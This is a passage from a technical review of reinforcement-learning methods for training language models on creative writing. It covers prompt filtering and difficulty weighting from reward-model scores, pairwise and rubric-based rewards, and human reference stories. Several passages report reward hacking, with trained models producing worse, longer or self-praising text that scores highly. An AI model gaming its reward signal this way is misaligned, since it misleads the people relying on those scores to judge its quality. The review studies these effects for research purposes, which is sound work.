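None of these experiments tested an explicit difficulty weight under noise. A trainer could do so in mathematics by computing the advantages from correct verdicts and the weights from corrupted ones, then comparing the result with a run in which both are correct. Any drop in performance would come from the weights alone. Corrupting all the verdicts for a given type of answer, and keeping that corruption fixed throughout the run, would make the errors more like those of a reward model that consistently underrates a certain kind of story.

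## Training experiments: choosing prompts by reward-model score

A difficulty weight for stories would use reward-model scores to decide how much each prompt counts. Several teams have used scores more crudely, to choose which prompts to train on.

### Dropping groups with uniformly high or low scores

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent used GRPO to train language models on creative writing. Their Bradley-Terry reward model was trained on 200,000 human comparisons. A second model checked whether each text met the explicit constraints in its prompt, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence.

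RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the score of every text that breaks a constraint, large enough to put it below the group's average. If $k$ of the $n$ texts break a constraint, and the best of those has score $r_{\max}$, then

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $\gamma$ is a safety margin. In the paper's example, three texts have a total score of 19, and the one that breaks a rule has a score of 8. With a margin of 1, the penalty is $(27 - 19)/2 = 4$. The text drops to 4 and the group's average to 5.

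The trainer uses two fixed score thresholds as a proxy for difficulty. It drops a group if all the scores are above the high threshold or all are below the low one. It also drops groups in which every text breaks a constraint, then samples new prompts to fill the batch.

Liao and colleagues took the idea of filtering from DAPO, but DAPO's filter removes only groups with identical rewards, which could not have changed the model. Continuous scores are almost never identical, so RLMR's filter removes groups that would have produced an update. It therefore depends much more on how accurately the scores identify prompts worth training on.

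The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude 4 Sonnet scored the answers to WritingBench's 1,239 prompts. WriteEval has 890 Chinese prompts. For each prompt, experts chose the best of six other models' texts, and a model wins if Claude 4 Opus prefers its text to the experts' choice. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Training | WritingBench score | WriteEval wins (%) | IFEval (%) |
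|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93 | 83.36 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95 | 80.41 |
| Average of writing score and constraint check | 7.13 | 6.40 | 84.04 |
| RLMR without the filter | 7.34 | 9.31 | 87.14 |
| RLMR with the filter | 7.93 | 11.56 | 86.65 |

The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for training on only the writing score. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the last two rows.

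The filter added 0.59 points on WritingBench, which is nearly three quarters of RLMR's lead over simple averaging. On WriteEval it added about 20 wins out of 890, which could be due to chance. The drop on IFEval amounts to two or three prompts.

The two marks may not explain all of the improvement, because the filter also removes groups in which every text breaks a constraint. For these groups, the penalty formula divides by zero, and giving every text the same penalty would not change any advantage. Without the filter, they would teach the model to write good texts that break the rules. But instruction following was about as good without the filter, so removing these groups probably mattered little.

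A more serious alternative explanation is that groups with uniformly high scores may also have tightly clustered scores, so that GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly amplifies noise. Dropping these groups would then help even if the scores did not measure competence. The comparison also covers only one model, and the human raters did not judge the version without the filter.

With fixed marks, a prompt offset can change whether the trainer keeps a group. The eight lighthouse stories have scores from −1.0 to 2.1, so the trainer would keep the group with marks at −2 and 2. If the reward model added 3.2 to every score, all eight would exceed 2 and the trainer would drop the group, although the stories and their advantages were the same. An offset that large may be rare, but an offset of 2 would be enough to drop a group with scores from 0.1 to 0.6. The gain on WritingBench suggests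 that offsets did not ruin the filter, but the experiment did not measure them.

### Training on the lowest-scoring prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a much larger experiment at ByteDance. They added five million new prompts, including many for creative writing, to an original million and found no improvement.

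They measured difficulty with a generative reward model, which compares the response with a reference text and scores it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For mathematics, the reference was a correct answer. For creative writing, it was the best of several earlier samples, as chosen by a Bradley-Terry reward model.

About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5, which would suggest that the model's responses were better than the references on nearly all of them. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and showed signs of reward hacking. The hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

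Their method, Pre-PPO, adds only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. Score distributions differ between domains, so the researchers first normalise the scores within each domain. Normalising removes an offset shared by all creative-writing prompts, but not an offset specific to requests for diary entries. It also hides any real difference in competence between domains.

On the researchers' harder test set, a model with about 150 billion parameters scored 35.1 overall when trained with Pre-PPO and 34.0 when trained on the original prompts. Some of the printed differences for individual skills don't match the scores beside them, but the overall difference does. The researchers didn't compare the selected prompts with a random tenth of the prompts, but adding the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% gave worse results than adding the lowest-scoring 10%, so extra data alone probably doesn't explain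 the gain.

The effect on writing is less clear, because the automatic tests had no category for it. Human ratings of creative tasks rose from 52.1 to 54.6 ($p = 0.09$), but that run also trained on code and mathematics first. In another test, putting the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back helped slightly. Shen and colleagues infer that the excluded creative-writing and role-play prompts were the harmful ones.

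The scores probably did not work by measuring competence. The researchers selected the prompts with a model of about 25 billion parameters and reused them for the larger model, whose competence on each prompt would have been different. High scores also often came from the reward model overrating a response rather than from the model's mastery of the prompt.

A difficulty weight might help for the same reason, since hacking that pushes all of a prompt's scores above the pass mark would also reduce the prompt's weight to zero. RLMR's high mark may have protected against hacking in a similar way. When Liao and colleagues trained on the writing score alone, that score rose the most, but responses grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and instruction following got worse.

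### Moving marks and predicted scores

A trainer can also adjust the score cutoffs as the scores change. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a small extension of a method for checkable tasks. The main method uses a prompt's past results to predict whether the model will now solve it always, sometimes or never, and trains on the prompts in the "sometimes" group. In mathematics, a small model trained this way did as well as one trained with DAPO's filter, using about a quarter of the rollouts.

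For the extension, they trained on number puzzles with a reward that combined the checked result with small continuous scores for the reasoning. They averaged each prompt's total rewards and prioritised prompts whose average fell in a middle band. Setting the band's boundaries at the 20th and 80th percentiles of recent averages worked better than fixing them at 0 and 1, and better than selecting prompts at random.

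Mao and colleagues call this preliminary, and in the checked result the averages stayed tied to true pass rates. With stories, moving the marks would correct for a general rise in scores, such as one caused by longer stories. But a prompt with a large positive offset would stay in the top fifth however bad its stories were, and about three fifths of prompts would fall in the middle band even if the model had mastered all of them.

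*The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treated a reward model's score as a question's true difficulty. The reward model gave answers to open-ended questions about images a score from 0 to 100, and a question counted as hard if the score was below 50. A small network then predicted this label from the language model's internal state before the model had written anything. Across two models and two datasets, the network gave a random easy question a higher predicted score than a random hard one 75% to 92% of the time.

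These results show that the scores are predictable, but not that they measure difficulty. A prompt offset depends only on the prompt, so the network could learn it too. If the reward model marked down every answer about charts, the network would learn to rate questions about charts as hard. Zhu and colleagues did not use the labels to train the language model.

### Choosing prompts by the spread of their scores

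The spread of a prompt's scores is unaffected by offsets. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure it by turning every pair of scores into a preference probability. For $n$ responses to prompt $x$,

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

Preference variance can't exceed 0.25, and it is zero if all the scores are equal. For the eight lighthouse stories it is 0.077, and adding 2 to every score doesn't change it.

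A simpler measure is the reward gap, the difference between a prompt's highest and lowest scores, which is 3.1 for the lighthouse stories. A single outlier can determine the gap, but it has less influence on the preference variance because it enters only seven of the 28 pairs among eight stories. With a gap of 3.1, the preference variance would be 0.052 if one story scored higher than seven tied stories, and 0.119 if the stories split into two tied groups of four.

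If a prompt's scores take only two values a fixed distance apart, preference variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses with the higher value. Preference variance is therefore a version of the steeper difficulty weight that needs no pass mark.

Guo and colleagues used preference variance to choose prompts for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. They prove that the size of the gradient from a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, calculated from the preferences implied by the model being trained. When a separate reward model supplies the scores, the bound includes extra terms, one of which is twice the reward model's largest error on any response. If that error is 0.125 points, the term is 0.25, which is the maximum possible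 preference variance, so the bound no longer helps in choosing prompts.

The researchers used reward models of three sizes to choose half the prompts from two datasets, HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) and WebGPT (factual questions), and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those prompts. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Dataset | Reward model parameters | Highest preference variance (%) | Largest reward gap (%) | Lowest preference variance (%) |
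|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8 billion | 35.1 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 3 billion | 35.8 | 33.7 | 34.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 1 billion | 36.4 | 35.3 | 33.8 |
| WebGPT | 8 billion | 35.4 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| WebGPT | 3 billion | 36.3 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| WebGPT | 1 billion | 35.2 | 34.3 | 34.1 |

Training on prompts with high preference variance beat training on prompts with a large reward gap in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Any one of these leads could be due to chance, but their consistency is encouraging. Prompts chosen with the smallest reward model worked about as well as those chosen with the largest, so selection may not need a very accurate reward model.

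Guo and colleagues say that the lead over the reward gap widens with the smallest reward model, but the evidence is mixed. In the table, the lead is greatest with the middle-sized reward model on both datasets. Without the length correction, the lead on HH-RLHF falls from 2.0 points with the largest reward model to 1.0 with the smallest.

A separate test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. Training on the tenth of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all of them. The paper describes the preference labels as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4. The test did not include a run on a random tenth of the prompts, so some of the benefit could come from training for fewer steps.

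Shen and colleagues measured how much the wording of five responses to each prompt differed. Their generative reward model, when scoring without a correct answer, gave clearly different scores only when the wording differed a lot. Scores based on a correct answer or a script did not follow this pattern. Stories have no correct answer, so choosing story prompts by the spread of their scores could favour prompts that produce very different texts and miss those where a small change makes a story much better.

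### Subtracting the noise

The spread of scores also includes noise. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with a similar problem by estimating the noise and subtracting it. They left the model that answers the questions unchanged and trained a second model to write better system prompts, the general instructions that the answering model receives before each question.

A question is useful for this purpose if some system prompts lead to more correct answers than others. Suppose the researchers test $N$ system prompts on one question, with $M$ answers each, and $p_n$ is the true pass rate under system prompt $n$. The expected variance of the measured pass rates is

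$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\frac{\overline{p_n(1-p_n)}}{M} + \text{Var}(p_n)$$

where the bar denotes an average over the system prompts. The first term comes from luck in sampling the answers, and the second from real differences between the system prompts.

If 16 system prompts each get 16 answers and pass rates are near one half, chance alone gives the measured pass rates a standard deviation of 0.12. If the observed standard deviation is 0.13, subtracting the variances leaves only about 0.05 for the standard deviation of the true pass rates.

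The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, serves as a difficulty weight elsewhere but is noise here. Choosing questions by their total variance would favour those with pass rates near one half simply because random variation is largest there.

Gao and colleagues chose two of 30 competition problems by the corrected variance. Training on this pair raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the next year's competition from 47.0% to 54.0%, while training on all 30 problems gave 47.2%. The second-ranked pair gave 50.1%. On an instruction-following test, however, training on all 64 prompts gave 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for the best 16 and 35.7% for the best four. Selection helped on the competition problems, where different system prompts worked best for different problems, but hurt on the instruction-following test, where the same instructions worked for most prompts.

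The correction is easy with 0/1 rewards because the pass rate determines the size of the sampling noise. Gao and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover continuous rewards. Scoring a story repeatedly would not reveal a Bradley-Terry reward model's errors, so a trainer would need human ratings to estimate them.

### The missing experiment

We found no published training run that calculates a pass rate from reward-model scores for stories or summaries and uses it to weight each prompt. RLMR trains on this kind of text, but it only keeps or drops each group.

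*DART-ES* (2026) does combine reward-model scores with a continuous difficulty weight, though for general instruction following. It trains with evolution strategies, which make random changes to copies of a model, score the copies, and move the model towards the changes that worked. The reward model ArmoRM scores every response, and the current model's own score on each prompt serves as a baseline. The weight for prompt $j$ is

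$$w_j = c + e^{-\kappa \bar u_j}$$

where $c$ and $\kappa$ are constants and $\bar u_j$ takes the place of the pass rate, so a lower $\bar u_j$ gives the prompt more weight. Comparing a copy's score with a baseline for the same prompt cancels the prompt offset. But it shows whether a change to the model helps on that prompt, not how good the model already is.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that calibration would make rewards comparable across prompts. If a reward of 0.8 meant an 80% chance that a response is correct, the average reward over a group of responses would estimate the pass rate without needing a pass mark. But the calibration would have to hold on each prompt separately, and stories still lack an agreed definition of success.

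A direct test is possible without that. A trainer could run GRPO on story prompts three times with the same reward model, changing only the prompt weights. The first run would weight all prompts equally, and the second would weight them by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ with a fixed pass mark. The third would shuffle those weights among the prompts at each step, to show whether any benefit came from matching weights to the right prompts. People would then compare stories from the three models.

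The same set-up could measure how much harm offsets do. The trainer would add a different constant to each prompt's scores before computing the weights, leave the advantages unchanged, and repeat the run with larger and larger constants. If the results hardly changed, either the weights were robust to offsets or they had little effect to begin with, and the shuffled run would help to tell which.

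## Training experiments: comparisons, rubrics and reference texts in place of absolute scores

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniCreative* that a score of "8/10" for a single story is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that scores vary with the difficulty of the prompt. *ArenaRL*, a method for training agents, addresses a related problem: when many answers are similarly good, scoring each one separately is noisy and can hide real differences.

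Absolute scores can also stop tracking quality during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the scores an LLM judge gave its stories under a fixed rubric. The scores climbed almost to the maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve.

Many teams have therefore turned to comparisons between responses, lists of specific criteria, or good texts written in advance. Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the prompt offset, since both share it. It also reveals differences that separate scores miss, as Landesberg's audit found, but it doesn't always prevent ties. *HumorRank* (2026), a benchmark for jokes, reports spurious ties from its LLM judge and traces them to an early prompt for comparing jokes in pairs.

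### One rollout as the reference

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained writing models at the Chinese company Alibaba with a generative reward model that reads two texts, writes a critique, and scores both from 0 to 10. Only the order of the two scores matters. A training step works as follows:

1. The language model writes a group of rollouts for one prompt, for example 16.
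2. The trainer picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The reward model compares every rollout with the reference.
4. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1.
5. The trainer drops the group if the results are too one-sided. With 16 rollouts, it keeps groups with 4 to 12 wins.

The researchers considered using a good response from an earlier step as the reference, but the model soon produced better ones. A reference from the current group improves along with the model.

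The filter in step 5 resembles DAPO's, but whether it drops a group depends on which rollout was randomly chosen as the reference, not on the prompt's difficulty. Suppose the reward model ranks all 16 rollouts consistently and without ties. The reference is then equally likely to have any number of better rollouts from 0 to 15, so the filter drops 7 in 16 groups on average for every prompt, however good or bad the stories are.

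The random choice also adds noise, because a story of middling quality gets +1 or −1 depending on which reference is drawn. Comparing every pair would remove this noise but take 120 comparisons per group instead of 15. Wei and colleagues draw a separate opponent for each rollout, so one unusual reference can't determine the results of the whole group.

Jia and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model. They ran the comparison twice, once starting from a base model and once from a model fine-tuned on examples.

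| Starting model | Training | In-house score | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | Bradley-Terry scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | Comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | Bradley-Terry scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two evaluations rank the training methods differently. The base model trained on Bradley-Terry scores began to write largely unreadable text, yet it got the highest WritingBench score in the table. The in-house scores look more credible here, but they come from a reward model that the researchers trained on annotated responses to the same 211 test prompts.

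Human evaluators saw only the fine-tuned versions, on 166 prompts. The model trained on comparisons clearly improved on its starting point: evaluators rated it better 47 times and worse 13 times. Against the model trained on Bradley-Terry scores, it won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment changed both the reward model and the formula for the advantages, so the table doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed.

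*Rewarding Creativity* comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward model. Its training method also compares each rollout with a random one from the group. The researchers trained one story model with a generative reward model and another in the same way but with a Bradley-Terry reward model. People preferred the first model's stories 62.7% of the time.

### What a win rate can reveal about difficulty

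Suppose a trainer compares every pair of rollouts in a group and gives each rollout its win rate as a reward. The $G$ rollouts play $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, and each comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\text{wins}_i}{G-1} = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)/2}{G-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If eight lighthouse stories are scored only by comparison with one another, their average score is one half whether they are all excellent or all terrible. A difficulty weight computed from this average would therefore be the same for every prompt and at every stage of training.

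The spread of the win rates is slightly more informative. If the judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If the stories are equally good and the judge chooses at random in each pair, the standard deviation is typically 0.19. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, a group with no real differences would therefore have a little over half the influence of a clearly ordered one, when it should have none. A judge with a consistent bias, such as a liking for ornate prose, would produce the full 0.33 even among equally good stories.

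To learn how good the model is, the trainer needs to compare its responses with texts from outside the group. *Tournament Style RL* describes a method that collects and ranks a small set of reference answers of varying quality before training. Each new response is then compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The method produced better results than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two language models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its results.

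Because the references never change, this win rate can rise from 0 towards 1 as the model improves, like a pass rate. If it rises from 30% to 60% on one prompt, the judge now prefers the model's responses to twice as many references.

Comparing win rates between prompts is harder. If published authors wrote the references for the lighthouse prompt and a weak model wrote those for a diary entry, the same model might win 20% of the time on the first and 80% on the second without being any better at diaries. The difference in reference strength then distorts the weights much as a prompt offset would. A trainer could reduce this problem by having the same few models write the references for every prompt. The win rate would then estimate competence relative to those models, which is a narrower measure than a pass rate in mathematics but still well defined.

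Judge errors also remain. If a judge picks the better text 70% of the time, the measured win rate can only range from 30% to 70%, and the weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ stays between 0.46 and 0.50. The range should narrow less when the true win rate is near 0% or 100%, because the texts differ more and the judge errs less. Reward hacking is a more serious problem. ByteDance's Pre-PPO experiment also compared responses with fixed references, and many that scored above their references were actually worse.

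### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues combined comparisons with a rubric. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares every pair of rollouts on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is clear, and each rollout's reward is its win rate. The trainer adds a criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

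The gradual schedule is a response to reward hacking. Models trained on one criterion alone for 200 steps kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained version 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. The researchers then tested the two parts of the method separately, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The first two columns give win rates against the untrained model, and the third gives a score that was 77.0 before training.

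| Training reward | FictionBench (%) | Creative Writing v3 (%) | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria at once | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

The comparisons produced most of the gain, raising win rates by 7 to 18 points. The gradual schedule added four points on one benchmark and one point on another, and lowered the score on the third. It may matter more in longer runs, since it helped keep the model's output varied.

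The judges in these tests were different models from the one that supplied the training rewards, so the results don't simply reflect a model learning to score well with its own judge. The size of the gain still depends on which model judges. On Creative Writing v3, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories only 59.2% of the time, and it gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's (40.0 against 40.8).

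Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so judging every pair on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per prompt, compared with 104 scores if each rollout is scored separately. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could recover the ranking from far fewer, well-chosen pairings.

Comparisons had a much smaller advantage over absolute scores on health questions. With the gradual schedule, training with absolute scores improved the model by 13.4% on the HealthBench test, and training with comparisons improved it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the small difference to how definite the criteria are. For example, a judge can check directly whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment. Separate verdicts on such criteria may be reliable enough to add up into a score.

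### The share of criteria met as a pass rate

Counting the criteria that a response meets is the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, write it as

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. If all the weights are equal and positive, $r$ is the share of criteria met. Its average over a group looks like a pass rate, and the trainer no longer has to choose a passing score for the whole story.

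Weighting prompts by the average share of criteria met can still favour prompts that teach the model nothing. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and all eight stories meet the same five. The average share is one half, so the weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is at its maximum, but the rewards are identical and give GRPO no training signal. A trainer could avoid this by computing a pass rate for each criterion and averaging the resulting weights. Each of the ten pass rates would be 0 or 1, so the prompt would get no weight.

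Differences in strictness between rubrics are harder to correct. One rubric for the lighthouse story might require an ending and a lighthouse setting. Another might require every scene to change the main character. The same eight stories could meet 90% of the criteria in the first rubric and 20% in the second, so the apparent difficulty of the prompt would depend on who wrote its rubric.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) directly control how strict the criteria are, though for a different purpose. A language model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Further filters remove redundant criteria and any that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's.

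In their tests of judges, four of the sample answers came from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Criteria that few of those answers meet are about equally hard for those two models to meet, whatever the prompt. The share of criteria met would therefore be roughly comparable across prompts, but it would depend on which models wrote the samples, just as scores against a fixed set of opponents depend on the opponents.

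The refinement made GPT-4o a much better judge on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Its accuracy was 55.6% with no rubric, fell to 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and rose to 73.3% with refined ones. The pattern was the same on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with accuracies of 67.1%, 55.2% and 73.7%.

The paper also reports that training with refined rubrics raised the reward of one small model by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier kinds of rubric. If each method's reward came from its own rubrics, as seems likely, those percentages partly reflect how strict the rubrics were. A model that starts out meeting 25% of strict criteria can improve by 160%, but one that starts out meeting 80% of lenient criteria can improve by at most 25%. However, the refined rubrics also improved results on two outside benchmarks.

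Adding criteria reduces noise only if their errors are fairly independent. Refinement raised the average number of criteria on JudgeBench from 7.4 to about 20. If the errors on any two criteria had a correlation of 0.3, 7 criteria would reduce noise as much as 2.5 independent ones, and 20 would reduce it only as much as 3.0. The method therefore gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to coincide.

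### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

*Writing-Zero* and *Rewarding Creativity* give conflicting evidence on whether training with a more accurate reward model produces better writing. In *Writing-Zero*, the generative reward model was 57.5% accurate on pairs of creative texts and the Bradley-Terry model 64.7%, yet training with the generative model gave better in-house scores. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the generative reward model was more accurate, at 68.3% against 54.1%, and people also preferred the model trained with it.

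Zhang and colleagues tested the link more systematically in September 2026. They kept the judge model fixed and varied how it gave its verdicts. With two judges, they used GRPO to train two small models on medical and scientific questions, then scored the results on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change. They measured accuracy on a separate, fixed set of responses.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Effect on training | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
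|---|---|---|
| Rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | No consistent change |
| Give the verdict before the critique instead of after | Best of three formats in 12 of 16, including ties | Highest of three formats in 5 of 8 settings |
| Judge all criteria in one call instead of separately | Better in only 6 of 16 comparisons | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

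Changing the order of critique and verdict, or the number of criteria per call, mostly moved the judge's accuracy and the training results in the same direction. Switching to ratings was the exception, most clearly with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings made this judge less accurate in all four settings, but the models trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in every setting. This gave GRPO more differences to learn from, which likely explains the result. Razin and colleagues had already shown that training can be slow even when a reward model ranks responses well, if the scores it gives them are close together. However, many of the test score differences are small relative to the variation between repeated runs, and 10 out of 16 is close to what chance would produce.

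GPT-OSS-120B both graded the trained models and was one of three models whose majority vote defined an accurate verdict. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with stronger models, and no people checked the results. The questions were also much more factual than a request for a story.

The *Writing-Zero* result probably has a different cause. The Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on existing texts, but training on its scores led to long, self-praising responses. After this training, the explanations in the base model's responses averaged 417 tokens or characters (the paper doesn't give the unit), compared with 58 after training on comparisons.

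### Rewards computed from a reference text

Jiang and colleagues use no judge during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads a good response to each prompt and lists the key points a response must cover, with short keywords for each. It also writes small programs that check stylistic features such as length and formatting. During training, a script computes a content reward and a style reward and averages them.

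For each key point, the script finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the rollout. It divides the length by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. If the keywords appear in the order keeper, storm, lamp, ship in the reference and keeper, lamp, storm, ship in the rollout, three of them can be matched in order, so the score is 3/4. The content reward is the average score over all key points. When there are several references, the script uses the best match for each key point.

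This reward has no random noise, and a response identical to the reference always gets a content reward of 1. All prompts therefore have the same maximum, unlike with Bradley-Terry scores. But the typical score for good work differs between prompts. A good summary of a court ruling has to mention the court and the verdict, so it will match many keywords. A good lighthouse story may leave out the reference's keeper and storm, and would then score near zero. A difficulty weight based on this reward would treat story prompts as hard no matter how well the model wrote.

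Jiang and colleagues tested the method on general instructions, not on stories in particular. Across five open-ended benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 when trained with their reward, 37.3 with a leading reward model, 37.2 with GPT-4o-mini judging against a rubric, and 31.6 with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Computing the reward added 0.71% overhead compared with training on random rewards.

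About four fifths of the lead over the reward model came from two tests of instruction following, where checks on length and format would likely help. On the two benchmarks that measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers, the leads were only 0.8 and 1.4 points. On another benchmark, the judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to the model that wrote the references, so it may favour answers that imitate them.

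### A human story in every group

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used human stories as references to train Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They bought 100 anthologies and had a language model write a prompt to fit each of 1,388 stories. Gemini 3 Flash scored the stories Qwen wrote during training against a rubric that adds points for qualities such as voice and subtracts them for faults such as clichés.

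Each group has five rollouts and the human story for the same prompt. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the rollouts alone, and the human story, with reward $r^*$, gets the advantage

$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the rollouts score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story scores 0.70. Once $\alpha$ has reached 0.4, the human story gets +1.70 and the best rollout +1.41, so training makes both more likely.

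Because the human story is left out of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the rollouts get the same advantages as they would without it. Rajendhran and colleagues describe the story as a way to maintain differences in reward within the group, but it only adds a push towards imitation, which grows as the rollouts' rewards become more alike. If the spread of those rewards halved in the example, the human story's advantage would double to +3.39, even if the remaining spread were mostly noise.

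GPT-5.4 scored the results on 180 new prompts, using the same rubric as in training.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | All lengths | Stories of 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Imitation of the human stories only | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO with the rubric judge | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with the rubric judge and human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |

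Most of the improvement came from the rubric judge. The human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest stories, but the researchers trained each version only once, so part of that gain could be due to chance. Two human annotators rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written each. The final model won 67.5% of the pairwise comparisons derived from their ratings against the untrained model, with ties counted as half a win. The annotators did not rate the version trained without human stories.

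Scoring the model with GPT-5.4 rather than Gemini 3 Flash, which was the judge in training, reduces the risk of an inflated result. However, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash again for a separate ranking by pairwise comparison. That ranking placed their model above Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts like those in training, whereas GPT-5.4's rubric scores put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead by 57.5 to 52.1. The paper rules out self-preference because Gemini 3 Flash also ranked its own stories below the trained model's. But a model trained on Gemini 3 Flash's judgements might well rank above it when Gemini 3 Flash is the judge. The two rankings also used different methods, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

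Story length was also a source of prompt offsets in the experiment. Short stories give the judge fewer sentences to criticise, so they scored too high until the researchers added a correction for length. Without the correction, prompts for short stories would have looked easier than they were.

A human story could also serve as a pass mark, although Rajendhran and colleagues did not use it that way. The judge scores the story and the rollouts for the same prompt, and the trainer counts how many rollouts score higher than the story. If the judge scored them all too high or too low by the same amount, this count would not change, but a count against a fixed mark, such as those in RLMR, could. The comparison with a human story would still be biased if the judge treated human and machine writing differently, as GPT-4o did when it chose AI-written paragraphs over human ones more than nine times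 in ten.

A human story may also be too high a standard. Before training, the model averaged 18.5 points and the human authors 68.7, so almost no rollouts would have passed, and nearly every prompt would have had a weight of zero. References at several levels of quality, as in *Tournament Style RL*, would include some that even a weak model could beat.
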